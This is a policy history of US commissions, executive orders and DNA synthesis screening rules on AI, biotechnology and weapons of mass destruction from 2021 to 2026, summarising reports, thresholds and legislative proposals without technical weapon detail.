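# US commissions and government policy on AI, biotechnology and weapons of mass destruction, 2021 to 2026

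## The 2021 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

Since 2021, several parts of the US government have tried to work out how artificial intelligence (AI) affects the dangers of biological and nuclear weapons. The results include two commission reports, an executive order and a series of Pentagon statements.

The use of AI to understand, design or make biological things is usually called AI and biotechnology convergence. It speeds up both useful research and possible misuse. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in the Biological Sciences* gives some ordinary examples, such as using AI to find the genetic basis of a trait, characterize the three-dimensional structure of a protein and design laboratory experiments. It adds that convergence can lower the technical and knowledge barriers to such work and so allow more people to do it.

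A general language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, learns mostly from text and can explain a procedure step by step. A biological design tool learns from data such as DNA or protein sequences and predicts or designs molecules. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a privately funded group at the Atlantic Council, wrote in 2026 that language models can now give meaningful technical guidance throughout the process of engineering a pathogen, while design tools can produce molecules that have never existed in nature. A language model might therefore help a beginner do what experts already can, and a design tool might help an expert make something new. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* describes help for beginners as a near-term prospect and AI-assisted design of pathogens as a more distant one.

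Government documents on these subjects differ considerably in force. A commission report is advice, which the President and Congress can ignore. An executive order binds federal agencies until a President revokes it, and it applies to private companies only where an existing law allows that. A statute lasts until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down. Congress enacts many commission proposals by including them in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense law it passes every year. Declaratory policy, a government's public statement of what it will or will not do, is binding only as long as the government chooses to follow it.

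### The commission and its mandate

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) as a temporary body through the NDAA for fiscal year 2019. According to NSCAI's *Preface* to the final report, Congress told the commissioners to consider competitiveness, research funding, workforce, ethics and the risks of military use, among other aspects of AI. The Cipher Brief's *A New Warfighting Paradigm* quotes the military part of the mandate, which included the law of armed conflict and "escalation dynamics," or how a conflict grows. The list in the preface does not mention biology. The commission seems to have included it under "associated technologies," a phrase that follows AI and machine learning in its statement of its task.

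Members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce picked the fifteen commissioners, as The Washington Times (2021) reported. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. The others included Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Jassy of Amazon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Chris Darby, who ran In-Q-Tel, the investment arm of the US intelligence agencies. It was a group with a lot of the AI industry in it. They approved the final report unanimously and submitted it on March 1, 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). (Some later accounts give January 2021, which is the date of a draft.)

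NSCAI's *Final Report* has two parts. Part I, "Defending America in the AI Era," covers threats and the government's use of AI, including in weapons. Part II, "Winning the Technology Competition," is about staying ahead of China, which the commissioners thought could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. They wanted the government to double non-defense spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and to keep the country at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. In The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race*, a critic complained that the report bolstered a belief, already common among senior policymakers of both parties, in a protracted struggle with China for global supremacy. The complaint is also relevant to biology, where the commissioners saw much of the problem as a contest with China.

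### Biology as a threat and as an industry

Chapter 1 of the NSCAI report, *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, lists AI-enabled biotechnology as one of five dangers, alongside AI-made propaganda, the harvesting of personal data, faster cyberattacks and attacks on AI systems themselves. The central claim, made in a single sentence, is that AI may give someone a pathogen "specifically engineered for lethality or to target a genetic profile," which the commissioners called "the ultimate range and reach weapon." They also thought AI could help people enhance human intelligence and physical attributes, and they expected US competitors to take more risks with biology than the United States would.

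Much of the rest is about China and its data. BGI Group, formerly the Beijing Genomics Institute, runs China's national gene bank. The commissioners noted that by June 30, 2020, it had also supplied more than 35 million Covid test kits to 180 countries and built 58 testing labs in 18 countries. In a podcast interview, Eye on AI's *Biodata as an instrument of National Power* (2020), Darby explained why this worried the commission. Larger and more varied collections of biological data let researchers train better algorithms and learn more from them. A country that collects the most can therefore pull ahead in medicine and biotechnology, and could then withhold drugs or key technologies from others. Darby added that Chinese law requires BGI to share data with the security services, and that the commission had little idea what BGI did with its collection. The commission treated biological data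 as a strategic asset in this sense, but Chapter 1 uses "national security asset" more broadly, to cover the data of citizens and businesses of every kind.

The remedies in Chapter 1 are modest next to the threat, and none would have required anything of AI developers or laboratories. The commissioners asked national security agencies to raise the profile of biosecurity and biotechnology, though they wrote more strongly in the executive summary that biosecurity "must become a top-tier priority." They asked the government to widen the National Biodefense Strategy to cover human enhancement, malicious use of genetic data, and novel ways a rival might use a lead in biotechnology. They also wanted officials to warn about foreign actors who obtain personal genetic information, with BGI as the main example.

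Part II returns to biology, this time as an industry. The commissioners put AI at the center of a group of seven linked technologies: biotechnology, microelectronics, quantum computing, 5G, robotics and autonomous systems, additive manufacturing and energy storage. The executive summary does not rank the seven. *AI and Synthetic Biology Are Critical to Future U.S. Competitiveness* (Work, 2021) made the case for biotechnology in particular. Scientists can read DNA cheaply and alter it with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but they often do not know which stretch of DNA produces which physical effect. AI can find those patterns in large data sets. Developers could then test a design in simulation before building it, which would make biology more like engineering and less like trial and error. Work cited an estimate that biotechnology could have a direct economic impact of up to $4 trillion a year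 within a decade, and warned that the United States might come to depend on China for key materials. So the commission proposed turning GenBank, the leading US genetic database, into a much richer biobank for AI analysis, and supporting domestic biotechnology manufacturing.

### The evidence for the biology claims

The commissioners cited no source for the sentence about engineered pathogens. The footnotes to the passage concern BGI and point to another chapter of the report. In the same chapter as the pathogen claim, the commissioners cited measured figures on cyberattacks, such as the share of malicious programs that change form to escape detection. The pathogen claim rested on something closer to an analogy. Covid-19 had shown how much damage a natural virus can do, and Darby said in the podcast interview that the thought of an engineered one was more troubling than the nuclear threat.

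It was a forecast, and the part about genetic targeting has the least evidence behind it. In August 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, still called pathogens tailored to particular genetic groups speculative (CNAS 2024). It took the idea seriously because such pathogens would change the incentives to use biological weapons, since they might not infect the country that released them, as ordinary contagious agents can.

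Using AI to design a deadlier pathogen looks less remote than it did, but it remains difficult. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) judged that creating new self-replicating agents is challenging at every phase, from design through building to testing, because a model would have to predict virulence and transmissibility as well as structure. Georgetown University's *AI Can Now Bioengineer Viruses. Should We Let It?* reports that scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute have since used AI to design the first genomes for viruses not found in nature. Those viruses are bacteriophages, which infect bacteria. They show that AI can design a whole working virus, but not that anyone can predict how a designed virus would spread among people or how sick it would make them.

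By 2026, the most concrete evidence of danger concerned AI's help to non-experts, which the commissioners' biology passage does not discuss. Researchers measure this help as uplift, meaning how much better a person does at a harmful task with AI than with ordinary resources such as the internet. According to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), controlled trials found that people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had a frontier AI model. Writing a plan is still far from having a weapon, and Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) reported that experts strongly disagree about the overall risk of a human-made pathogen. But the finding suggests that the commissioners were right that AI would increase biological risk, and wrong to focus mainly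 on rival states with big gene banks.

They had firmer evidence on those gene banks in 2021, though it showed access rather than misuse. The test-kit figures established BGI's reach. Work went further, arguing that the kits enabled BGI to analyze and keep the entire genome of every person it tested. A standard Covid test looks for the virus's genetic material, so reading the patient's genome would be a separate step, and Work gave no example of BGI doing this.

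### Nuclear launch and autonomous weapons

Chapter 4 of the report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, recommends that the United States publicly affirm that only human beings can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and press Russia and China to make the same commitment. It recommends including the US affirmation in the next Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's periodic statement of nuclear policy.

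The pledge would not have changed US practice, because a 2020 Pentagon handbook already stated that the use of nuclear weapons requires the President's explicit authorization. The commissioners wanted the public statement so that rivals would have less reason to fear a surprise strike by an AI system and might make pledges of their own. They admitted that nobody could verify such pledges but thought they would help anyway. They compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, because each state has less reason to build a risky automated system if it is confident that the others keep humans in charge.

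This is closer to an assurance game, in which both sides prefer mutual restraint and only fear of the other drives them away from it. Reassuring words can therefore change behavior, whereas they would give a player no reason to hold back in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting whatever the other does. The commissioners conceded in a footnote that fear might not be the only motive. A leader who trusts machines more than subordinates to carry out a launch order could automate anyway, and a political agreement would probably not change that.

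The commissioners had reason to doubt that Russia or China would match the pledge. Public reports indicated that Russia had once installed a "dead hand" system to automate launch authorization, and Chinese participants in unofficial talks had hesitated to say that China would make the same commitment. If neither country agreed, the commissioners wanted an international campaign to condemn the refusal. They still accepted many uses of AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people and systems that warn of attack, inform the President and carry launch orders. In another footnote, they endorsed AI for early warning, detecting launches and checking one sensor against others to weed out false alarms.

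The commissioners also recommended talks on crisis stability, roughly how well two sides can get through a crisis without either feeling pushed to strike, because a launch pledge does little about a conventional war that machines speed up until nobody has time to calm it down. The United States already had a channel with Russia, the Strategic Security Dialogue, but none with China, because Beijing had resisted US attempts to start one for nearly a decade. The commissioners suggested that the three countries might eventually agree on rules for encounters between autonomous military systems, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. The countries might also build in "automated escalation tripwires," which would prevent automatic escalation in certain situations unless a human stepped in.

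The commissioners opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, which select and strike targets without human intervention. States had discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. Checking compliance would require foreign inspectors to read the code inside a weapon at short notice, which states were unlikely to accept. The commissioners also expected that Russia and China would not keep any promise they made, so a treaty would mainly constrain the United States and its allies. They saw a humanitarian case for the weapons as well. In one study they cited, misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualty incidents that US forces caused in Afghanistan, and better target recognition might prevent some of those incidents. The commissioners were open to limits on specific types of weapon once there was a way to verify compliance.

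The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* reports that supporters of a ban in the human rights and arms control community doubt that fully autonomous weapons can comply with the laws of war at all. Just Security's *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons Increases Risks* raises a narrower objection, that the person who uses such a weapon does not choose the specific target. The commissioners treated unpredictability as a cause of escalation but said much less about what it means for civilians nearby.

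This objection challenges the commissioners' central claim about responsibility, which is that a human who authorizes an attack on a target or group of targets remains accountable even if the later steps run without a human. The claim is reasonable when the person knows roughly what the weapon will hit, but much weaker when the weapon waits for a long time in a changing place such as a city. The commissioners recognized this and wrote that an urban deployment might need more frequent authorization than one underwater or in space. They trusted commanders to make these decisions well because of existing Pentagon procedures, chiefly a 2012 directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and senior approval before development and again before fielding. Those procedures cover only American weapons, and the commissioners found little evidence that competitors had equivalent ones.

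The commission's two main positions also seem slightly inconsistent. It rejected a weapons treaty partly because nobody could verify it, but recommended a nuclear pledge that nobody could verify either. This is probably because the pledge didn't require the United States to give up anything it wanted, so even an unreliable promise from a rival was a gain. A ban would have taken away weapons that the commissioners thought the country needed.

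### What became of the recommendations

The commissioners sent recommendations to Congress throughout 2020, before the final report. They also drafted statutes and executive orders for officials to use. Defense One (2020) reported that some of their workforce and talent proposals were in versions of the NDAA for fiscal year 2021. In the preface to the final report, the commissioners wrote that Congress had adopted "a number" of their recommendations in that act, but they did not say how many.

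The nuclear recommendation was the most successful. The Pentagon included a human-in-the-loop commitment in its next Nuclear Posture Review, in October 2022, and China and Russia later made looser statements, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. But as of July 2026 the association knew of no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put the principle into practice. The commissioners had also asked Washington to keep opposing a ban on autonomous weapons, but to develop standards of practice with allies and fund research on verifying future agreements and keeping such weapons from spreading. The United States endorsed the 2024 "Blueprint for Action" from a summit in South Korea on responsible military AI, according to the association.

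Progress on biology is harder to trace. In 2022 the White House's *National Biodefense Strategy and Implementation Plan* updated the 2018 strategy, as the commission had wanted. Its definition of biodefense is based on natural, accidental or deliberate biological incidents that affect people, animals, plants or the environment. The commission's wider idea of a biological threat included human enhancement and a rival's lead in genetic data, which do not fit easily within that definition.

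The government moved slowly on biological data. In March 2023 the White House announced a goal of sequencing one million microbial species, one of its biotechnology aims described in the Congressional Research Service's *Digital Biology*. Congress created another commission, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), through the NDAA for fiscal year 2022, as the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025) explains. When NSCEB reported in 2025, it was still asking the government to treat biological data as a strategic resource. NSCEB's *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource* noted that the National Center for Biotechnology Information, the federal center that runs GenBank, kept its data sets in separate databases that were not designed for the combined use that training an AI model requires.

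## The 2023 executive order's rules on AI and CBRN weapons, and what replaced them

The commissioners had asked nothing of the companies that build AI, but President Joe Biden imposed requirements on them in an order he signed on October 30, 2023. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) fills 36 pages in the Federal Register and covers subjects ranging from privacy to immigration. In the parts on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, Biden told AI developers to report to the government and federal agencies to study the danger. He also used research grants to press DNA suppliers to check their orders. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement, but his officials took up the DNA rules and eventually made them stricter.

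### Which AI models had to be reported

The order's main term, "dual-use foundation model," means a model that is trained on broad data, is useful in many contexts and has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The model must also be good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would be. The order's first example of such a risk is "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons. The other two are powerful cyberattacks and escape from human control.

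A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against misuse. This is sensible, because the government needed to know what the model could do if the safeguards failed. The CBRN example fits a chatbot that coaches a beginner much better than a biological design tool that helps a trained virologist, and a model that only handles DNA is hardly useful in "a wide range of contexts." The order covered design tools separately, through the thresholds described below.

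To reach private companies, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the President powers over industry for national defense. He directed the Commerce Department to require developers of these models to disclose their training plans, their measures to protect the finished models from theft, and the results of red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws and dangerous abilities. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had written guidance on such tests, companies were to report the results of any they had run on whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons.

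So a company that had run no such tests during that period had no results to report, and the reporting duty gave the government no power to block a model's release, even if the results were alarming. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but had not finished it when the administration changed. No court ruled on whether a law about defense production covers safety tests on software.

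### The compute thresholds

It is hard to know before training whether a model will help anyone build a weapon, so the order used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a stand-in until Commerce could define something better. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second had to report those too. At full speed, such a cluster would take about 11.5 days to reach the general threshold and 17 minutes to reach the biological one.

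Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute and its partners, shows how far apart the two thresholds are. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the units of data a model reads. (For each token, the model does roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and the training software does about four more to work out how to correct it.) Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single letter of DNA:

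6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 operations

Training Evo 2 took about 22 times as many operations as the biological threshold and about a forty-fifth as many as the general one. The developers announced the model in February 2025, a month after the revocation, so they did not have to report it. They had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data. A compute threshold does not reflect that precaution, because training a model on harmless DNA takes about as many operations as training it on dangerous DNA.

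The lower threshold made sense in 2023, when molecules were designed mostly with specialized models far smaller than the leading chatbots, but it fits less well now. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins using reasoning and code, with specialized models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. The largest general models would probably have crossed 10^26 anyway, but a model just below that line, trained mostly on text, could be good at biology, or at running other people's design tools, and cross neither threshold. A better trigger would be a test of what a model can do with the tools available to it. But a company can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test, so the biological threshold would still be useful as an early warning about specialized models.

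### What the studies found

Biden also wanted the government to be able to test models itself. He gave the Energy Department, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, 270 days to plan tools to test whether AI systems could produce threats, including nuclear, chemical and biological ones. The department was to build the tools "solely for the purposes of guarding against these threats" and also develop guardrails. The work depended on available funds.

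Section 4.4 of the order dealt with CBRN threats, "with a particular focus on biological weapons." It gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to assess how people might misuse AI to make CBRN weapons and to recommend rules for training, releasing and using models. The department sent its report to the President in April 2024. It concluded that AI could lower the barriers for attackers at every level of skill, and that known weaknesses in US biological and chemical security rules would make the problem worse. This was a forecast, and the trials that have since measured uplift give it better support than it had at the time.

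The order required the Pentagon to commission the other study from the National Academies, on how AI could increase or reduce biological risk and whether the government's pathogen data were safe to use for training. The study, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, came out in March 2025, after Trump had revoked the order. It found that AI tools could design individual molecules but not yet a new virus, partly because the right training data did not exist. It recommended watching for new data sets that might change this.

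The finding about viruses was out of date before the year ended, at least for viruses that infect bacteria (bacteriophages). Scientists at Stanford and the Arc Institute designed bacteriophage genomes with models from the Evo family.

### DNA orders and the 2024 framework

Laboratories routinely order custom DNA from companies that make it. Nucleic acid synthesis screening means checking those orders, and the customers who place them, for signs of danger. It works the same way whether a person or an AI system designed the sequence. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes synthesis as the key chokepoint for catching misuse, because it is where a digital sequence becomes physical material.

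Companies that sell synthetic nucleic acids began screening orders voluntarily. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002, which showed that the technology could be misused. The government first issued voluntary guidance in 2010. Biden's order directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write a framework for suppliers. Agencies that fund life sciences research were then to require grantees, as a condition of funding, to buy only from suppliers who followed it.

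OSTP released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on April 29, 2024. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *For Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers*, suppliers had to compare orders with the sequences of regulated pathogens and toxins. If an order matched, they had to confirm that the customer had a legitimate use for it and belonged to a legitimate institution, and report the order if they had reason to doubt either. Suppliers chose their own screening software and confirmed their own compliance in a signed statement that they renewed each year.

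### Revocation and a missed deadline

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025, item ggg). (The Johns Hopkins page gives January 25.) The revocation did not automatically cancel what agencies had done under the old order. Trump told two senior advisers to review those actions and have them withdrawn, replaced or amended as appropriate. The screening framework stayed online, and some funding agencies had already written it into their terms, but Mehta and Hopkins note that its legal standing was now in question.

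The framework's first stage was due to take effect on April 26, 2025. Nine days later Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety of biological research, which gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. He wanted stronger enforcement and a way to extend screening to research that receives no federal funding. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, such research makes up an estimated 25% of the work on human pathogens in the United States.

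The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* notes that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described gene synthesis screening as a critical safeguard. The plan called for replacing voluntary attestation with enforcement and for giving suppliers a way to share information about suspicious customers. It also asked a center at NIST to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

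The August deadline passed without a new framework. Staffing may be part of the reason. The White House's senior biosecurity official, Gerald Parker, resigned in July 2025, and Mehta and Hopkins report that cuts to budgets and staff stalled important biosecurity work at the Department of Health and Human Services. Suppliers spent more than a year with a framework that the government had promised to replace. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), had warned about this kind of "policy whiplash" and called for Congress to put the requirement into law.

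The administration moved back toward oversight of AI models in 2026, though mainly because of cyberattacks. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. It encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes this oversight as voluntary, with no licensing or required clearance. The order did not restore Biden's requirement that companies share what they learned about biological weapons.

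The following month, the White House issued a separate policy on high-risk life sciences research. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes National Institutes of Health director Jay Bhattacharya, who wrote that some categories of research are too risky to pursue and that institutions would be accountable for how they assess and report the rest.

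### The screening policy of November 2026

The replacement for the 2024 framework, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), was released on November 5, 2026, fifteen months late. The fullest account is *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), by two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit.

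The policy applies to anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another grantee. They may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers (machines that make DNA inside a lab) only from certified "Adherent Suppliers." To qualify, a supplier must verify its customers and run every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of DNA and RNA, through a screener that NIST has verified. A sequence of 50 nucleotides is far shorter than a typical gene.

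NIST is to write the standards and maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. It will also test screeners and suppliers by simulating attacks. Mackelprang (2025) had requested a similar arrangement on behalf of a research consortium in *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292*. Under that proposal, suppliers would pass an outside assessment by January 2026.

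| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for suppliers | The suppliers themselves | NIST, through verification and testing |
| Shortest stretch screened | 200 nucleotides, then 50 from October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Benchtop machines | Built-in screening from October 2026 | Machine refuses any job that a verified screener has not authorized, with limited offline use |
| Who reports suspicious orders | Suppliers | Suppliers, and screeners directly |
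| How long suppliers keep records | At least 3 years | At least 8 years |

The penalties apply to the buyers. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government, so a university that takes grant money while ignoring the rules may face a fraud case.

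The government is phasing in the requirements over 340 days, and they take full effect in October 2027. Biden's framework would have introduced the 50-nucleotide standard in October 2026. The two administrations ended up wanting much the same rule, and the change of government delayed it by about a year. The later version adds independent checking, which seems a bigger improvement than anything else in the table, because a supplier's promise to screen means little if nobody knows whether its software works.

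Biosecurity specialists mostly welcomed the rules. Wang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("The US issues new rules on synthetic DNA"), relays interviews from the journal *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but was unsure whether NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rules apply only to newly made benchtop machines. They encourage manufacturers to buy back or replace machines already in laboratories, but don't require it. Gronvall also wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital readiness, which would help against a pandemic of any origin.

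*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) called the policy "a big step." Although the three work for Sentinel Bio, a funder that has championed screening for years, they expect advances in AI to strain current methods and say they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped working well enough.

### Privately funded buyers

The main criticism of NSTM-6 is that it does not cover buyers who use their own money. Private labs, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that do not screen orders. The policy text expresses hope that screening will spread to all orders, but NTI found no mechanism to make that happen. Trump asked for a way to reach these buyers in May 2025, but a funding condition cannot reach them.

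Some of the gap may close without new rules. A supplier that serves both universities and private firms may find it simpler to screen everyone. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US customers account for 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, which gives foreign suppliers a reason to meet American standards. But drug companies are among the largest buyers, and a supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) cites an expert estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders went unscreened even before the new policy raised the standard. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that an outsider can identify.

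Two bipartisan bills would cover private buyers. Republican Senator Tom Cotton and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, in January 2026. It would require every supplier selling to US customers to screen, and would set up audits and adversarial tests. In June, researchers, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter, according to GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on August 31 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026).

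NTI wants the next Congress to merge the two bills early in its term, which begins in January 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce them because unfinished bills expire when a Congress ends. Under NTI's proposal, the Commerce Department would issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years, and NIST would test screeners against AI-designed sequences. A statute would be harder to undo than NSTM-6, which a future President can revise just as Trump replaced Biden's framework.

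The case for lighter rules is reasonable. Large suppliers can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, so a mandate could protect the large ones from competition. Mehta and Hopkins, who favor binding requirements, take this risk seriously. They also warn that forcing suppliers to use outside screening services too soon could shrink the market, and that a mandate without reliable ways to measure screening could become a paperwork exercise. Technology also changes quickly, and Congress is slow to update laws.

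These arguments support careful timing and free public standards more than they support leaving screening voluntary. Under voluntary rules, a company that screens pays for something its competitors can skip, and the preamble to NSTM-6 acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete at this disadvantage. That probably helps explain why major US synthesis companies have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole domestic market.

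## The 2025 report of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology

In April 2025, as the deadline for DNA screening under Biden's framework approached, NSCEB sent Congress its plan for biotechnology as a whole. Congress had asked the commission to find the methods and investments needed to "advance and secure" American biotechnology, according to the Congressional Research Service. Most of the plan is about growth rather than protection.

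NSCEB's *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025) lists eleven commissioners. Senator Todd Young, a Republican, chaired the commission, and Michelle Rozo was vice chair. Three more commissioners were members of Congress: Senator Alex Padilla and Representatives Stephanie Bice and Ro Khanna. Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the NSCAI, was also a commissioner. The others came from industry, universities, defense and intelligence. Over two years, the commissioners and their staff consulted more than 1,800 people. The commission approved the report unanimously and also issued a classified annex.

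### The three-year deadline

The commissioners concluded that China had made biotechnology a priority for twenty years and was "quickly ascending to biotechnology dominance." They warned that if the United States did not act within three years, it risked a setback from which it might never recover. They recommended that the government spend at least $15 billion over five years, largely to attract private investment.

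According to the commission's report, researchers in the United States published 45% of the world's most-cited papers in 2010 on synthetic biology (the engineering of living things), and Chinese researchers published 13%. By 2023 the American share had fallen to 7% and the Chinese share had risen to 60%. Companies based in China launched 3% of clinical trials in 2013 and 28% in 2023. The report also cites a 2024 industry survey in which 79% of US biopharmaceutical companies relied on contractors based in China for at least part of their manufacturing.

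These figures show that China has caught up fast, but they don't establish a three-year deadline. The commissioners also wrote that the United States still leads in biotechnology research and development, and has capital markets four times the size of China's. Their main precedent, semiconductors, doesn't really support the idea that a lost lead can't be regained. They wrote that the United States nearly lost the ability to make leading-edge chips, then became a hub for advanced chipmaking again after Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in 2022. That recovery was expensive, which is a good reason to act early.

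### Biological data as the scarce input

Much of the commission's urgency came from AI. The commissioners argued that biology is changing from a field of discovery into a field of design, as chemistry did in the 1880s and physics in the 1940s. Like Robert Work in 2021, they expected AI to find patterns in large biological data sets. They thought researchers could then design something without fully understanding how it works.

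The commission's main example is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. AlphaFold depended on the Protein Data Bank, a collection of protein structures that scientists had built over decades, mostly by working them out one at a time. Every entry had to meet strict standards for quality and description. Most biological data are much less consistent, because even laboratories in the same organization store them differently. Researchers can spend months combining data sets to answer a single question. American natural history collections hold an estimated 800 million to 1 billion specimens, most of which researchers have barely used.

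The commission proposed a Web of Biological Data (recommendation 4.1a), a single entry point through which researchers could find and combine data from many sources. The Energy Department would choose one of its national laboratories to run it. The laboratory would test the system on existing data sets for the first two years, then start connecting all federally funded biological data. The commission put the cost at $700 million over five years.

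A shared entry point is not much use if the data behind it don't fit together, so the commissioners also asked for a standard (4.1b), at a cost of $890 million. NIST would define "AI-ready" biological data. At a minimum, the data would have to:

- work with the Web of Biological Data
- carry machine-readable descriptions, so that other people can reuse them
- allow conversion to a common scale, so that researchers can pool them with other data sets
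- include all controls (the comparison measurements in an experiment) and outputs
- be available in raw, unprocessed form
- be accessible to other software within a year of collection

NIST would spend two years writing the definition and checking that it did not overburden researchers, then three years implementing it. Large data sets produced with federal money would eventually have to comply, with exemptions granted case by case. Two smaller proposals would create new data. One is to sequence the genomes of plants, animals, fungi and bacteria on public lands, starting with five national parks. The other is to fund at least five new "cloud labs," automated laboratories that scientists control remotely.

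The commissioners wanted access controls in the Web of Biological Data from the start, but their examples of sensitive data, such as health records, farm yields and manufacturing conditions, mostly concern privacy and trade secrets. Elsewhere they defined sensitive biological data as data that could identify a person or group. Their examples do not include data on what makes a virus spread or kill, although they said the list was not exhaustive and left much of the detail to later decisions. This gap is significant because the developers of Evo 2 chose to leave risky viruses out of its training data, and the builders of a national database for training AI would face the same choice on a much larger scale.

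### Safety and security proposals

The report's main proposal on misuse is recommendation 4.4a. The commissioners thought the existing system was slow and scattered. The government relied on moratoria, which stop research altogether, and on lists of dangerous organisms, which work poorly for new threats. It had taken 13 years to update its guidance on DNA synthesis screening. Several agencies inspected the same laboratories and asked the same questions, and many of them saw biosecurity as peripheral to their main work.

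The commissioners suggested that a single body, probably in the Commerce Department, take over most of this. It would look for new risks, pay for safety research, promote good practice, enforce the rules and work with other countries. It would enforce synthesis screening and license every laboratory at the two highest of the four biosafety levels, where scientists handle the most dangerous pathogens. It would also run a whistleblower system and a way to report accidents without blame.

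The body would have little authority over AI models. None of the 49 recommendation titles mentions testing them, and the closest reference in the text of recommendation 4.4a is to "lab testing of equipment and advanced tools." The commissioners treated AI here mainly as a way to improve safety, for example by judging whether an unfamiliar DNA sequence is dangerous. A diagram of the federal activities to consolidate includes Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump had already revoked.

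The defense chapter treats misuse mostly as something rivals might do. The commissioners cited State Department assessments that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programs and that some Chinese research may violate the treaty banning such weapons. They asked Congress to require investors to tell the government when they fund certain kinds of Chinese biotechnology (3.3a), and to have the Commerce Department consider blocking sales of some advanced equipment to all of China (3.3b). But they conceded that export controls would gain less time than they had for computer chips, because much of the value in biotechnology lies in people, data and know-how.

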